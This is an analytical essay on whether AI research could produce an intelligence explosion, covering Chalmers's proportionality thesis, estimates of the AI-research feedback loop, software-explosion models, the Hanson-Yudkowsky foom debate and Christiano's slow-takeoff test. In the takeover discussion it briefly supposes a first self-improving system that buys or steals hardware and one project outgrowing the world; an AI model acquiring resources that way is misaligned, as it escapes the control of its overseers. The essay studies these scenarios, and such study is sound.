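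Whether a quantity accelerates can depend on the scale used to measure it. If the number of zeros in A doubles every year, A grows faster than any exponential, but its logarithm grows exponentially, and the logarithm of that grows linearly. An infinity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if A becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date.

Some scales, however, produce an infinity from ordinary progress. Suppose an AI system makes ten mistakes in every hundred hours of work, and engineers remove one of those ten each year. The number of mistakes falls linearly and reaches zero after ten years. The average time between mistakes grows hyperbolically, from 10 hours at the start to 20 after five years, 50 after eight, 100 after nine and infinity after ten. The infinity means only that the system has stopped making mistakes on that kind of work.

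Ord says that a widely used measure of AI progress has the same problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially, or perhaps faster, in recent years. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a system could reliably do the kinds of computer task in METR's test at any length. The system might still be unable to learn on the job, or need far more examples than a person does. METR couldn't measure an infinite horizon anyway, because its tasks only go up to 16 hours.

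He compares this to a mistake about black holes. The first mathematical description of one had an infinity at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that the infinity came from the coordinates rather than from the black hole. A curve that shoots upwards on one measure of AI could likewise be an artifact of that measure. The curve would be stronger evidence of an explosion if generation times were also falling, since a longer time horizon doesn't by itself mean a faster loop.

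### Chalmers's argument from better designers

Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion does not require anything to become infinite. He builds on Good's chain of machines that each design a better one, and expects it to lead to superintelligence. He describes superintelligence as being as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The argument depends on the premise that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis. If designers who are 10% better always produce systems that are 10% better, intelligence passes a hundred times the human level within 49 generations. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, intelligence levels off about 21% above the human level. Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for long enough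 in one line of systems.

Chalmers also claims that the step from the first AI smarter than any human to superintelligence would take only decades, which depends on how long each generation takes. At two years each, 49 generations take 98 years. He assumes that each generation also runs twice as fast as the last, so all 49 fit into four years. That version meets both of Ord's conditions and would go on to infinity. If no generation could take less than a month, it could not reach infinity, but the 49 generations would still take only about seven and a half years. A minimum generation time therefore weakens Chalmers's conclusion much less than shrinking gains would.

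A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied the argument. A superteacher would be better than any existing teacher at every part of teaching, including teaching teachers, so there should be a teaching explosion. Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the human brain limits how far this can go. The parody shows that a loop isn't enough to cause an explosion without the proportionality thesis, which needs evidence for each kind of loop.

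Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis in the case of AI. He observes that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person allowed Turing to invent the computer, while the average person invented nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the very start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also objects that Turing was an exceptional designer, and that some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent but couldn't have done what he did. Both objections seem right. Chalmers himself says that his argument may depend largely on the thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

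Thorstad also gives reasons to think the thesis is false. One is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The gains at chess and Go are linear on the Elo scale but exponential when measured by the odds of winning. This doesn't help Chalmers much, because he accepts that his argument fails on some scales, and nobody has supplied the kind he asks for, which would match ordinary ideas of intelligence.

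Another of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find. He cites an estimate that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, while chips kept doubling in capacity about every two years. That means each doubling took only about 14% more research than the one before. In the simple version of Solomonoff's loop, each doubling of speed also doubles the rate of research. If each doubling also needed 14% more research than the last, the doublings would take 2 years, 1.14 years, 0.65 years and so on, and speed would become infinite after about 4.7 years instead of four. Diminishing returns at that rate would hardly slow the loop, though returns might diminish faster in AI research.

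His point about bottlenecks is a stronger objection. If nine tenths of a process can be made faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. If a generation takes a year at first, no later one can take less than about five weeks, so Chalmers's 49 generations would need at least about five years. If half of the year went on things that AI couldn't speed up, such as building chip factories or waiting for experiments, the 49 generations would need about 25 years, even if each one still brought the full 10%.

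## How strong the feedback loop in AI research is so far

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the strength of the feedback loop from published trends and what AI companies have disclosed. They tentatively conclude that the loop is getting stronger but can't yet sustain an acceleration by itself.

Self-sustaining acceleration here means that AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the computing power for training stay fixed. This is a weaker condition than progress becoming infinite, and it may hold for a while and then fail. It also differs from full automation, because progress could slow even if AI systems did all the research.

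### Two loops that have to add up to more than 1

Cunningham and colleagues measure each step of the loop by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. They write A for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train a system of given ability, and C for the capability of AI systems. Progress accelerates when

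$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The first term measures how existing algorithms affect the search for new ones, leaving aside any help from AI. In industries from farming to semiconductors, it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, *Estimating idea production*, for a similar finding about software.

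The second term describes the loop through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable systems, which then find better algorithms faster. The two elasticities multiply because the effect has to pass through both steps. The sum corresponds to r in Ord's equation, so 1 is again the threshold.

Suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.2%. The second term is then 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the sum is 0.8 and progress fades unless people add more researchers or chips. If each 1% gain in capability instead speeds up the search by 0.4%, the sum is 1.2 and progress accelerates.

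### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

To apply the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and computing power for experiments into a single quantity, research effort. The condition is then that the product of three factors exceeds 1.

One factor is the return to research, estimated as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both assumed to triple every year, so the ratio is 1.

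They also estimate how much capability developers gain from better algorithms, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, tripling the computing power used for training has added about seven points. They assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

The remaining factor is how much each extra point raises research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for it, so they work out how large it would have to be. With a return of 1, each tripling of efficiency makes further progress so much harder that research effort also has to triple to keep up the pace. The seven points that come with it would have to supply that tripling, which works out at about 15% a point. (Strictly, 0.15 is a change in the logarithm. Compounded from one point to the next, it is nearer 17%.)

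Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so by this calculation the company would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by 15%.

They compare this threshold with a rough estimate of the productivity gain so far. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet together with Claude Code, a system that writes and runs programs with little supervision. At the time, researchers could not show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

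### How much the estimate could move

The fourfold gain is the weakest input. It comes from staff judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues call it "very likely to be an overestimate". Technical workers surveyed by METR reported that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which over 16 points is a gain of only 2% to 4% per point. The fourfold figure also comes from the published safety assessment of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity and capability gains refer to different systems.

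Faster staff also raise research effort by less than the survey suggests, because staff are only one input. The paper cites an estimate that salaries make up a third of the cost of training models. If the same share applies to research costs overall, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises total research effort by a factor of about 1.6. That lowers the 9% to 3%.

The 9% could also be too low for this test, because it is an average over the period since February 2025, while the condition concerns the gain from the next point. Cunningham and colleagues think this gain is increasing, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the gain had risen in a straight line from zero, it would now be twice the average, slightly above the threshold.

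The threshold is also uncertain. The table shows its value under other published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, still assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Research effort needed per point |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 42% |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 18% |
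| 3 times | First stage of training | 15% |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 13% |
| 10 times | All stages | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. But research effort may have grown more than threefold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coders had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than progress, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

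Cunningham and colleagues describe a second way to estimate the missing factor but can't complete it. An older study implies that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. How much that adds to total research effort depends on the share of research spending that goes on running them, which no company publishes. If the figure is 30%, the share would have to be about half for one point to add 15% to total effort. If it is 15%, even spending the entire budget on AI researchers would not quite be enough. That makes a self-sustaining loop look further away, though the study dates from 2023, before companies used AI agents in this way.

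The loop was probably below the threshold over this period, because the corrections to the fourfold figure are large and mostly lower it. The calculation is much less informative about the loop's current strength, and we can't use it to estimate a date for crossing the threshold.

The calculation also leaves out economic feedback loops, in which better AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. In the full version of the condition, these loops add to the loop through algorithms, so their combined strength could exceed 1 even if no single loop's does. Cunningham and colleagues omit the economic loops partly because these loops work more slowly.

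### Compute, data and judgement

An elasticity measured today may fall later if another input runs short, most obviously computing power. Only about 10% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into the final training of its products, and most of the rest went into experiments. If a thousand AI researchers have to share the chips that a hundred people used, many of them will be waiting for results.

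Algorithms may also need more computing power to be of any use. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that recent improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

where T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but improving it from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing. In such a world, AI researchers could discover excellent algorithms and have no machine big enough to run them on.

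That would be a severe limit, but the historical pattern may exist only because developers expected to have ever more chips and so looked for methods that work well with many of them. If the supply of chips stopped growing, developers could look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. That supply is less secure than it was. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

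Researchers disagree about how much AI progress depends on better data. In a 2025 essay, Beren Millidge argued that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as removing bad text from the training set. Developers can gain from such filtering only once. Ho and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If so, a shortage of data would matter less. AI systems may also be able to produce some of the data they need by designing practice tasks for later systems.

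The limit on judgement is easier to observe. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human work on the same task cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but gained almost nothing after the first few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, on a task where many people had already competed for some time.

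According to *Does AI speed up research?*, agents in March 2026 could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The paper compares this to picking apples with a robot that can reach only the low branches. A person and a robot may each have picked four apples, but only the person can reach a fifth. Counting discoveries would therefore exaggerate how close AI is to replacing researchers.

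Uneven ability of this kind could produce a spurt that ends on its own. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training, it can at most halve that cost. Progress then stalls until somebody improves the other process. A forecaster who measured the loop during the spurt would find an elasticity above 1 and might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

An acceleration might also stay within a few fields. The loop needs AI to get better at improving algorithms, which computers can often check automatically, but not at running a hospital or persuading a client. Cunningham and colleagues think that an acceleration in such narrow skills is more likely in the near term than one in all skills. Good's loop could then run at full speed without causing what Hanson would count as a singularity, because the economy's growth rate would hardly change.

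### What models predict after full automation

Forecasts of an explosion usually concern a later stage, when AI can do all of the research. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) assume that AI has reached this stage and hold the stock of chips fixed. Any further acceleration must then come from software, meaning algorithms, training methods, data and the programs around a model.

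They expect the pace to jump at once, because companies could run far more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether it then keeps rising depends on the ratio of software progress to the growth in research effort behind it. In image recognition, for example, the computing power needed to run a system of constant accuracy fell to one eighteenth between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Across several such fields, they find that software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown, which would put the ratio above 1. AI companies might then go from the first fully automated research to dramatically better systems within months.

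This agrees with Cunningham and colleagues more than it seems to. Once AI does all the research, doubling efficiency roughly doubles the number of researchers, so the loop's strength depends only on the return to research, not on the hard-to-measure steps in the middle. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at exactly 1, which would place a fully automated loop on the boundary between fading and accelerating. A small revision to that figure would move the loop to one side or the other.

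The two groups measure effort differently, however. Eth and Davidson count researchers. But the stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3 times a year, and some of the software progress must have come from the extra experiments those chips allowed. Crediting all of it to researchers overstates their productivity, which matters a great deal for a feedback loop running on a fixed stock of chips. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs need less computing, so the same chips can do more. They accept that these limits would slow progress but think an explosion could still happen.

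In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis beyond software. In their model, several fields of research help each other, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. Growth can then accelerate even if the feedback within each field is too weak to cause this on its own. For example, a 1% advance in either of two fields might speed up further progress in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. If only one field advanced, its progress would slow down. If both advance by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is enough for growth to accelerate.

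Their simulation assumes that AI takes over all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. It reaches a singularity, in the sense of an infinity, within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. The result depends heavily on this condition, which requires steady progress on the tasks that are hardest for AI. The simulation doesn't estimate when, or whether, software research will be fully automated.

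All these models also assume that adding researchers always speeds up progress, however many there already are. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) thinks this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test one change before starting on the next. He proposes that effective research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the number of researchers or the technology for dividing work among them.

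What happens then depends on how quickly that technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual models are right.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

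The last case would look much like one of Hanson's transitions.

Trammell expects AIs that do research to be much easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy of an AI starts out knowing everything the other copies know, and copies can share code and results immediately. But identical copies tend to make the same mistakes. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion.

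His argument weakens the inference that Eth and Davidson draw from history. Algorithms improved faster than research effort grew, but past teams were too small to reach the limit he describes, so this doesn't settle whether a loop with fixed inputs would explode. Slower improvement would have ruled out an explosion in his model too. He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem for the same length of time, to find out when the extra agents only repeat each other's work.

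### Thorstad's doubts about sustained growth

Thorstad rejects the idea of an intelligence explosion because it would require very fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by many orders of magnitude. In Bostrom's model, for instance, intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad holds that such a claim starts out improbable, so its defenders need strong evidence and can't just show that it is possible.

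The size of that burden depends on the claim. Cunningham and colleagues ask only whether progress is speeding itself up at a given moment, and someone could answer yes without predicting a thousandfold increase. Thorstad grants that research in a young field may have constant or even increasing returns for a while, so he could accept that the loop had crossed the threshold and still expect it to fall back below soon afterwards.

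He adds a medical example to his semiconductor example of ideas getting harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easily caught fish go first. The difficulty comes from which fish are left, so replacing human anglers with machines doesn't remove it.

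The models already allow for this, since they all include a term for ideas getting harder to find. The dispute is over the size of that term, and drugs and farming are poor guides to its size in software. Thorstad has the stronger argument on whether high returns would last. The measurements that Eth and Davidson use cover short periods in a field that was growing quickly. They can show that returns to software research have been high, but not that returns would stay high over a millionfold improvement, because even a slight decline in returns with each round of improvement would add up over many rounds.

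He also points to physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. An explosion that needs better chips would be delayed by the time it takes to build factories, power stations and mines. A software explosion avoids this delay, which is why Eth and Davidson study it separately. But software also has limits. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the code that controls a chip already uses half of the chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast.

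Each tripling of computing power has added about seven points to the Epoch index, which closely matches the pattern Thorstad found in chess and Go. But these linear gains are compatible with an accelerating loop. If every seven points more than tripled research effort, progress would speed up even though each tripling of computing power still added only seven points. The outcome depends on how much each point adds to research, which can't be inferred from the trend in scores. Cunningham and colleagues note that their condition gives the same result whichever scale they use for capability.

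### Whether the record shows a break

If the feedback loop had begun to accelerate, AI progress should be getting faster. Computing power for training has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Even without acceleration, these trends together should raise the Epoch index by a baseline of roughly 17 points a year.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. The pace increased once, in 2024, and has been fairly steady since. AI's contribution to AI research can hardly have caused that increase, because Claude Code appeared only in 2025, and in a trial from the first half of that year, AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

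A large change in the pace of research would show up on the index quite soon. If algorithms improved twice as fast, with efficiency rising ninefold a year instead of threefold, the score would gain an extra seven points a year. A 10% speedup would add less than one point a year, which is smaller than the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and too small to distinguish from noise. Buying more chips also raises the score, so the index can't distinguish that from a stronger feedback loop.

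Companies' own figures show a much sharper change, but in how they use AI. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the amount of code each engineer there adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That figure would show if the company had failed to adopt AI, but it is a poor measure of research, because agents can write long programs for small gains and many experiments are held up by a shortage of chips, not code. The share of OpenAI's research computing power that goes to AI coders rose a hundredfold, but this is little evidence of what the company gets in return, except that managers thought it a worthwhile use of the computing power.

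Favaro and Clark also tested judgement, which is closer to what the feedback loop requires. They compared Claude's decisions about how to proceed with AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is evidence that human judgement is becoming less of a bottleneck. But choosing a good next step in somebody else's project is easier than deciding which project to start.

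In technical tests of AI research, the best systems usually beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but they often fail at complicated debugging. Such tests can show AI taking over one task after another, but they can't measure how much the remaining tasks slow research as a whole, and the strength of the feedback loop depends on that.

Forecasters who considered a break in the trend thought it possible but unlikely. In a small study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20% that the growth rate of effective computing power, which counts both chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Such a change would be easy to see on the Epoch index, which would rise by more than 40 points a year. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor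 without help by the end of 2028. These forecasts are compatible, because a company could automate all of its research and each improvement could still take as long as the last.

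## What the framing implies for the speed and spread of an AI takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to transforming the world. Its speed is how quickly the world changes, and its spread is how many people, companies and countries keep pace. The two can vary separately. World output could double every month while thousands of firms competed, or a single firm could slowly buy up an economy that never grew more than 5% a year. In a local takeoff, or "foom", one project outgrows the rest of the world combined.

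Hanson's list of growth modes suggests a takeoff that is fast but shared. Farming and industry both sped up growth, yet no single farm or factory outproduced everyone else. Hanson made this case against Yudkowsky in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and the two debated again in person in 2011.

### Hanson's case for a shared takeoff

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. Hanson opens with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to spend millions on tools unusually good at improving one another. It would keep the improvements to itself until its costs were low enough to enter and dominate most industries. He asks what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. He says that such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in history have substantially changed how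 fast the world economy grows.

The closest real case Hanson knows is that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. By 1968 his team could show a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson argues that if a head start in a powerful general technology lets a small group take over, this team should have had a decent chance. Instead, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thinks a few big insights weren't enough without thousands of small ones from a large community of builders and users.

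Engelbart is only one case, and he differed importantly from UberTool by demonstrating his inventions in public. His tools also left people doing all the thinking, so the slowest part of the improvement loop never got faster. Yudkowsky titled one of his replies "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". Engelbart's failure is reasonable evidence against a takeoff by a small team with better tools, but much weaker evidence about a takeoff by machines that replace the team.

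Hanson then lists fifteen factors that affect how far ahead the winner of a competition finishes. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. It narrows if competitors buy from each other, use common standards or find out what the others are doing. With more competitors, the best is further ahead of the average but closer to the second best.

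Hanson's earlier transitions differ greatly in how far the winners displaced their rivals. The form of life we belong to seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. Farming and industry produced far less lopsided results, which he attributes mainly to information leaking out. People could copy a neighbour's crops or a foreign factory's machines, and shared standards made copying easier.

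Britain industrialised generations before most of the world, but it never came close to producing more than the rest of the world combined. At industry's later pace of a doubling every 15 years, a 60-year head start would let an economy grow 16-fold before others began. Britain never grew that fast, and other countries copied what it did.

However, Hanson's evidence for sharing comes from only two transitions, and the older ones on his list are evidence against it. Whether AI resembles farming or the first living things depends on how easily rivals can copy it, which we can't infer from the growth rates.

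### Whether human brains break the comparison

Yudkowsky thinks farming and industry are the wrong comparison. He asked Hanson what distinguished Engelbart from the two times something really had taken over the world, one of which was the rise of human brains. His own answer was mostly "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output feeds back into its resources or its design. Hanson added many of Yudkowsky's suggestions to his list of factors, but said he wasn't sure he understood this one. He also saw no reason why AIs would build on their own successes more than human teams with tools do.

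*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) makes the argument more clearly. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get a larger brain, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all three. On this view, every growth rate in Hanson's data comes from a world in which whatever was doing the improving stayed the same, so the data provide little evidence about a world in which it changes.

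Hanson's method takes what forecasters call the outside view, which predicts a case from similar past cases and ignores its details. Yudkowsky objects by citing the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas's warning that a pattern in past data can fail once the conditions behind it change. Yudkowsky wants people to work out what an AI gains from each round of investment in its own thinking, and then discard the answers that are inconsistent with history.

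He illustrates this with the nuclear pile that Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. When each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to watch it and shut it down after 28 minutes. It was slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If each neutron had led to 1.0006 new ones without counting the delayed ones, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew only the graph of past readings could have kept adding uranium with no idea how close the pile was to this faster reaction, which Fermi knew from his understanding of the atoms.

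This is a good reason to distrust Hanson's doubling time of a few weeks, but it doesn't support any particular alternative. Yudkowsky admits that we have no strong grasp of how hard it is to improve thinking in a general AI. He relies on history too, because he has no equivalent of Fermi's physics. He says evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so the returns on better brains did not collapse. He calls this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified".

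Human brains also fit his theory less well than they first seem to. If humans have never been able to redesign their brains, that kind of recursion can't be how they took over. Hanson's idea about leaks explains the outcome at least as well, since chimpanzees can't copy human brains. And the winner was a whole species, whose many groups competed with and learned from each other.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes for AI. In a "fizzle", each gain in intelligence takes exponentially more computing power, and AI hardly matters. In a "combustion", AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking and the growth rate rises with their share, but no single AI matters much compared with seven billion people. He attributes roughly this view to Hanson but notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed it. In an "explosion", the first system to get lasting returns from improving itself rewrites its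 software and buys or steals more hardware before anyone has to build a chip factory.

A takeoff would resemble combustion if AI systems depend on chips, data and ideas from thousands of firms, because a gain in one place would soon help the others. It would resemble an explosion if one system can get most of what it needs to improve from its own code, and its owner could then keep the gains. Measurements of the feedback loop in AI research can't yet distinguish these cases, because the loop was probably still too weak to sustain an acceleration when it was measured.

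### Christiano's test of a slow takeoff

In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander says Paul Christiano has taken over the gradualist side of this debate from Hanson. Machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation, which Hanson had expected to come first. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments and proposed a test.

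AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) quotes Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, which requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He adds that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before a two-year doubling, and so on. "Complete" means that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins. If the two could overlap, every takeoff would count as slow, because output at least doubles over any four years that include the one-year doubling.

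Hanson's example of the next transition, a three-year climb from a doubling time of 15 years to one of 2.3 weeks, fails this test. The first one-year doubling begins about 2.7 years before the midpoint of the climb. Output grows only about 1.5-fold in the four years before that, and no earlier four-year period has more growth, because growth is always speeding up. The economy first completes a four-year doubling about eight months into the one-year doubling.

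The result depends on how long the growth rate takes to climb. In the table, only that time changes, while the starting and final growth rates stay the same.

| Climb from 10% to 90% | Growth in output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Christiano's category |
|---:|---:|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.2 times | fast |
| 3 years | 1.5 times | fast |
| 5 years | 1.9 times | fast |
| 7 years | 2.4 times | slow |
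| 10 years | 3.2 times | slow |

The dividing line is at about 5.4 years, and Hanson's own estimates fall on both sides of it, so whether Hanson, the original gradualist, expects a slow takeoff depends on which estimate we use. Bostrom, in categories that AI Impacts also quotes, calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. By his definitions, most of the climbs in the table are moderate.

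AI Impacts applied Christiano's test to the past, asking whether the economy had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling in four times as many. It found two cases. World product doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, probably having never before doubled in as few as 24,000 years. Both cases fall around the rise of farming, and the Industrial Revolution doesn't meet the test.

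This agrees with Hanson's fitted curves, in which farming arrived much more abruptly than industry relative to the old doubling time. But the agreement isn't independent, because AI Impacts took most of its figures from DeLong's series, as Hanson did. Industry passed the test, but an industry-like transition can still fail it, because Hanson's three-year climb is shorter relative to the old doubling time than the industrial one was. A climb proportional to industry's would last about seven years and count as slow.

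AI might also develop gradually while the economy speeds up suddenly. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which AI is a separate sector of the economy that grows much faster than the rest. The AI sector is too small to affect the total for years, and by the time it does, it is about to overtake everything else.

A reply to the post works out when this happens. Suppose that AI can do everything people do, so total output is the sum of what people and AI produce, and that AI's output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a year when AI's output rises from one to three times human output, which takes the total from two to four times human output. Over the previous four years, AI's output grows from almost nothing to match people's, which nearly doubles the total. Ordinary growth in human output supplies the rest of that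 doubling, so the takeoff is slow. If AI's output quadrupled every year, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only about half as much as people, and the takeoff would be fast.

Tripling each year is therefore close to the dividing line. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, so recent trends don't clearly favour either side of Christiano's test. Revenue is not the same as output, though, and this growth rate may not last until AI matches human output.

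### How often technologies jump

Sudden progress in a technology might make a local takeoff more likely, because whoever made the advance would be well ahead. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looks for such jumps in the past. It measures a jump by how many years early it came. If a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress in five years, so it came 95 years early.

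The researchers examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years in 20 of them and one of at least a hundred years in 15. In all, they counted 88 jumps from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. The first transatlantic telegraph cable put message speeds about 2,000 years ahead of schedule, and nuclear weapons put the energy in a given weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead.

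These figures exaggerate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. The finding about which kinds of measure jumped is more useful.

| What the trend measures | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A feature of a product, such as a ship's size | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A basic physical quantity, such as light intensity | 8 | 4 | 3 |
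| How well a product does its job | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Jumps were common in single features and rare in measures closer to what people want. The Eiffel Tower put the record for the tallest structure about 10,000 years ahead of its trend, but few people needed a structure that tall. Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar. The pattern is only suggestive because the last two rows contain so few trends, but it fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth in whatever people are trying hard to improve.

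The number of jumps also depends on the trend assumed. The largest Royal Navy ships jumped more than ten years ahead of a linear or exponential trend eleven times in tonnage and six times in weight, but never jumped that far ahead of a hyperbolic trend. The *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian steamship, was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend and 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one.

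The study looks for sudden rises in a level, whereas Hanson's singularities are jumps in a growth rate. A few of its cases did involve a lasting change in growth rate. After the printing press, the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 43 years instead of every 104. That speed-up of about 2.4-fold is much smaller than the 60-fold speed-up Hanson credits to industry.

The researchers found no jump of ten years or more in the two AI trends they checked. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was image recognition, where they looked at AlexNet, the 2012 system that started the current wave of neural networks. The AlexNet result is weak evidence, because they had only two years of earlier competition results from which to draw a trend.

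### Whether smooth trends predict anything

Christiano's main argument, discussed in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that should already transform the world almost as much. He finds it implausible that growth would go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%, as he says it would in a fast takeoff. Even in Hanson's three-year climb, growth would be between 10% and 100% for nearly two years.

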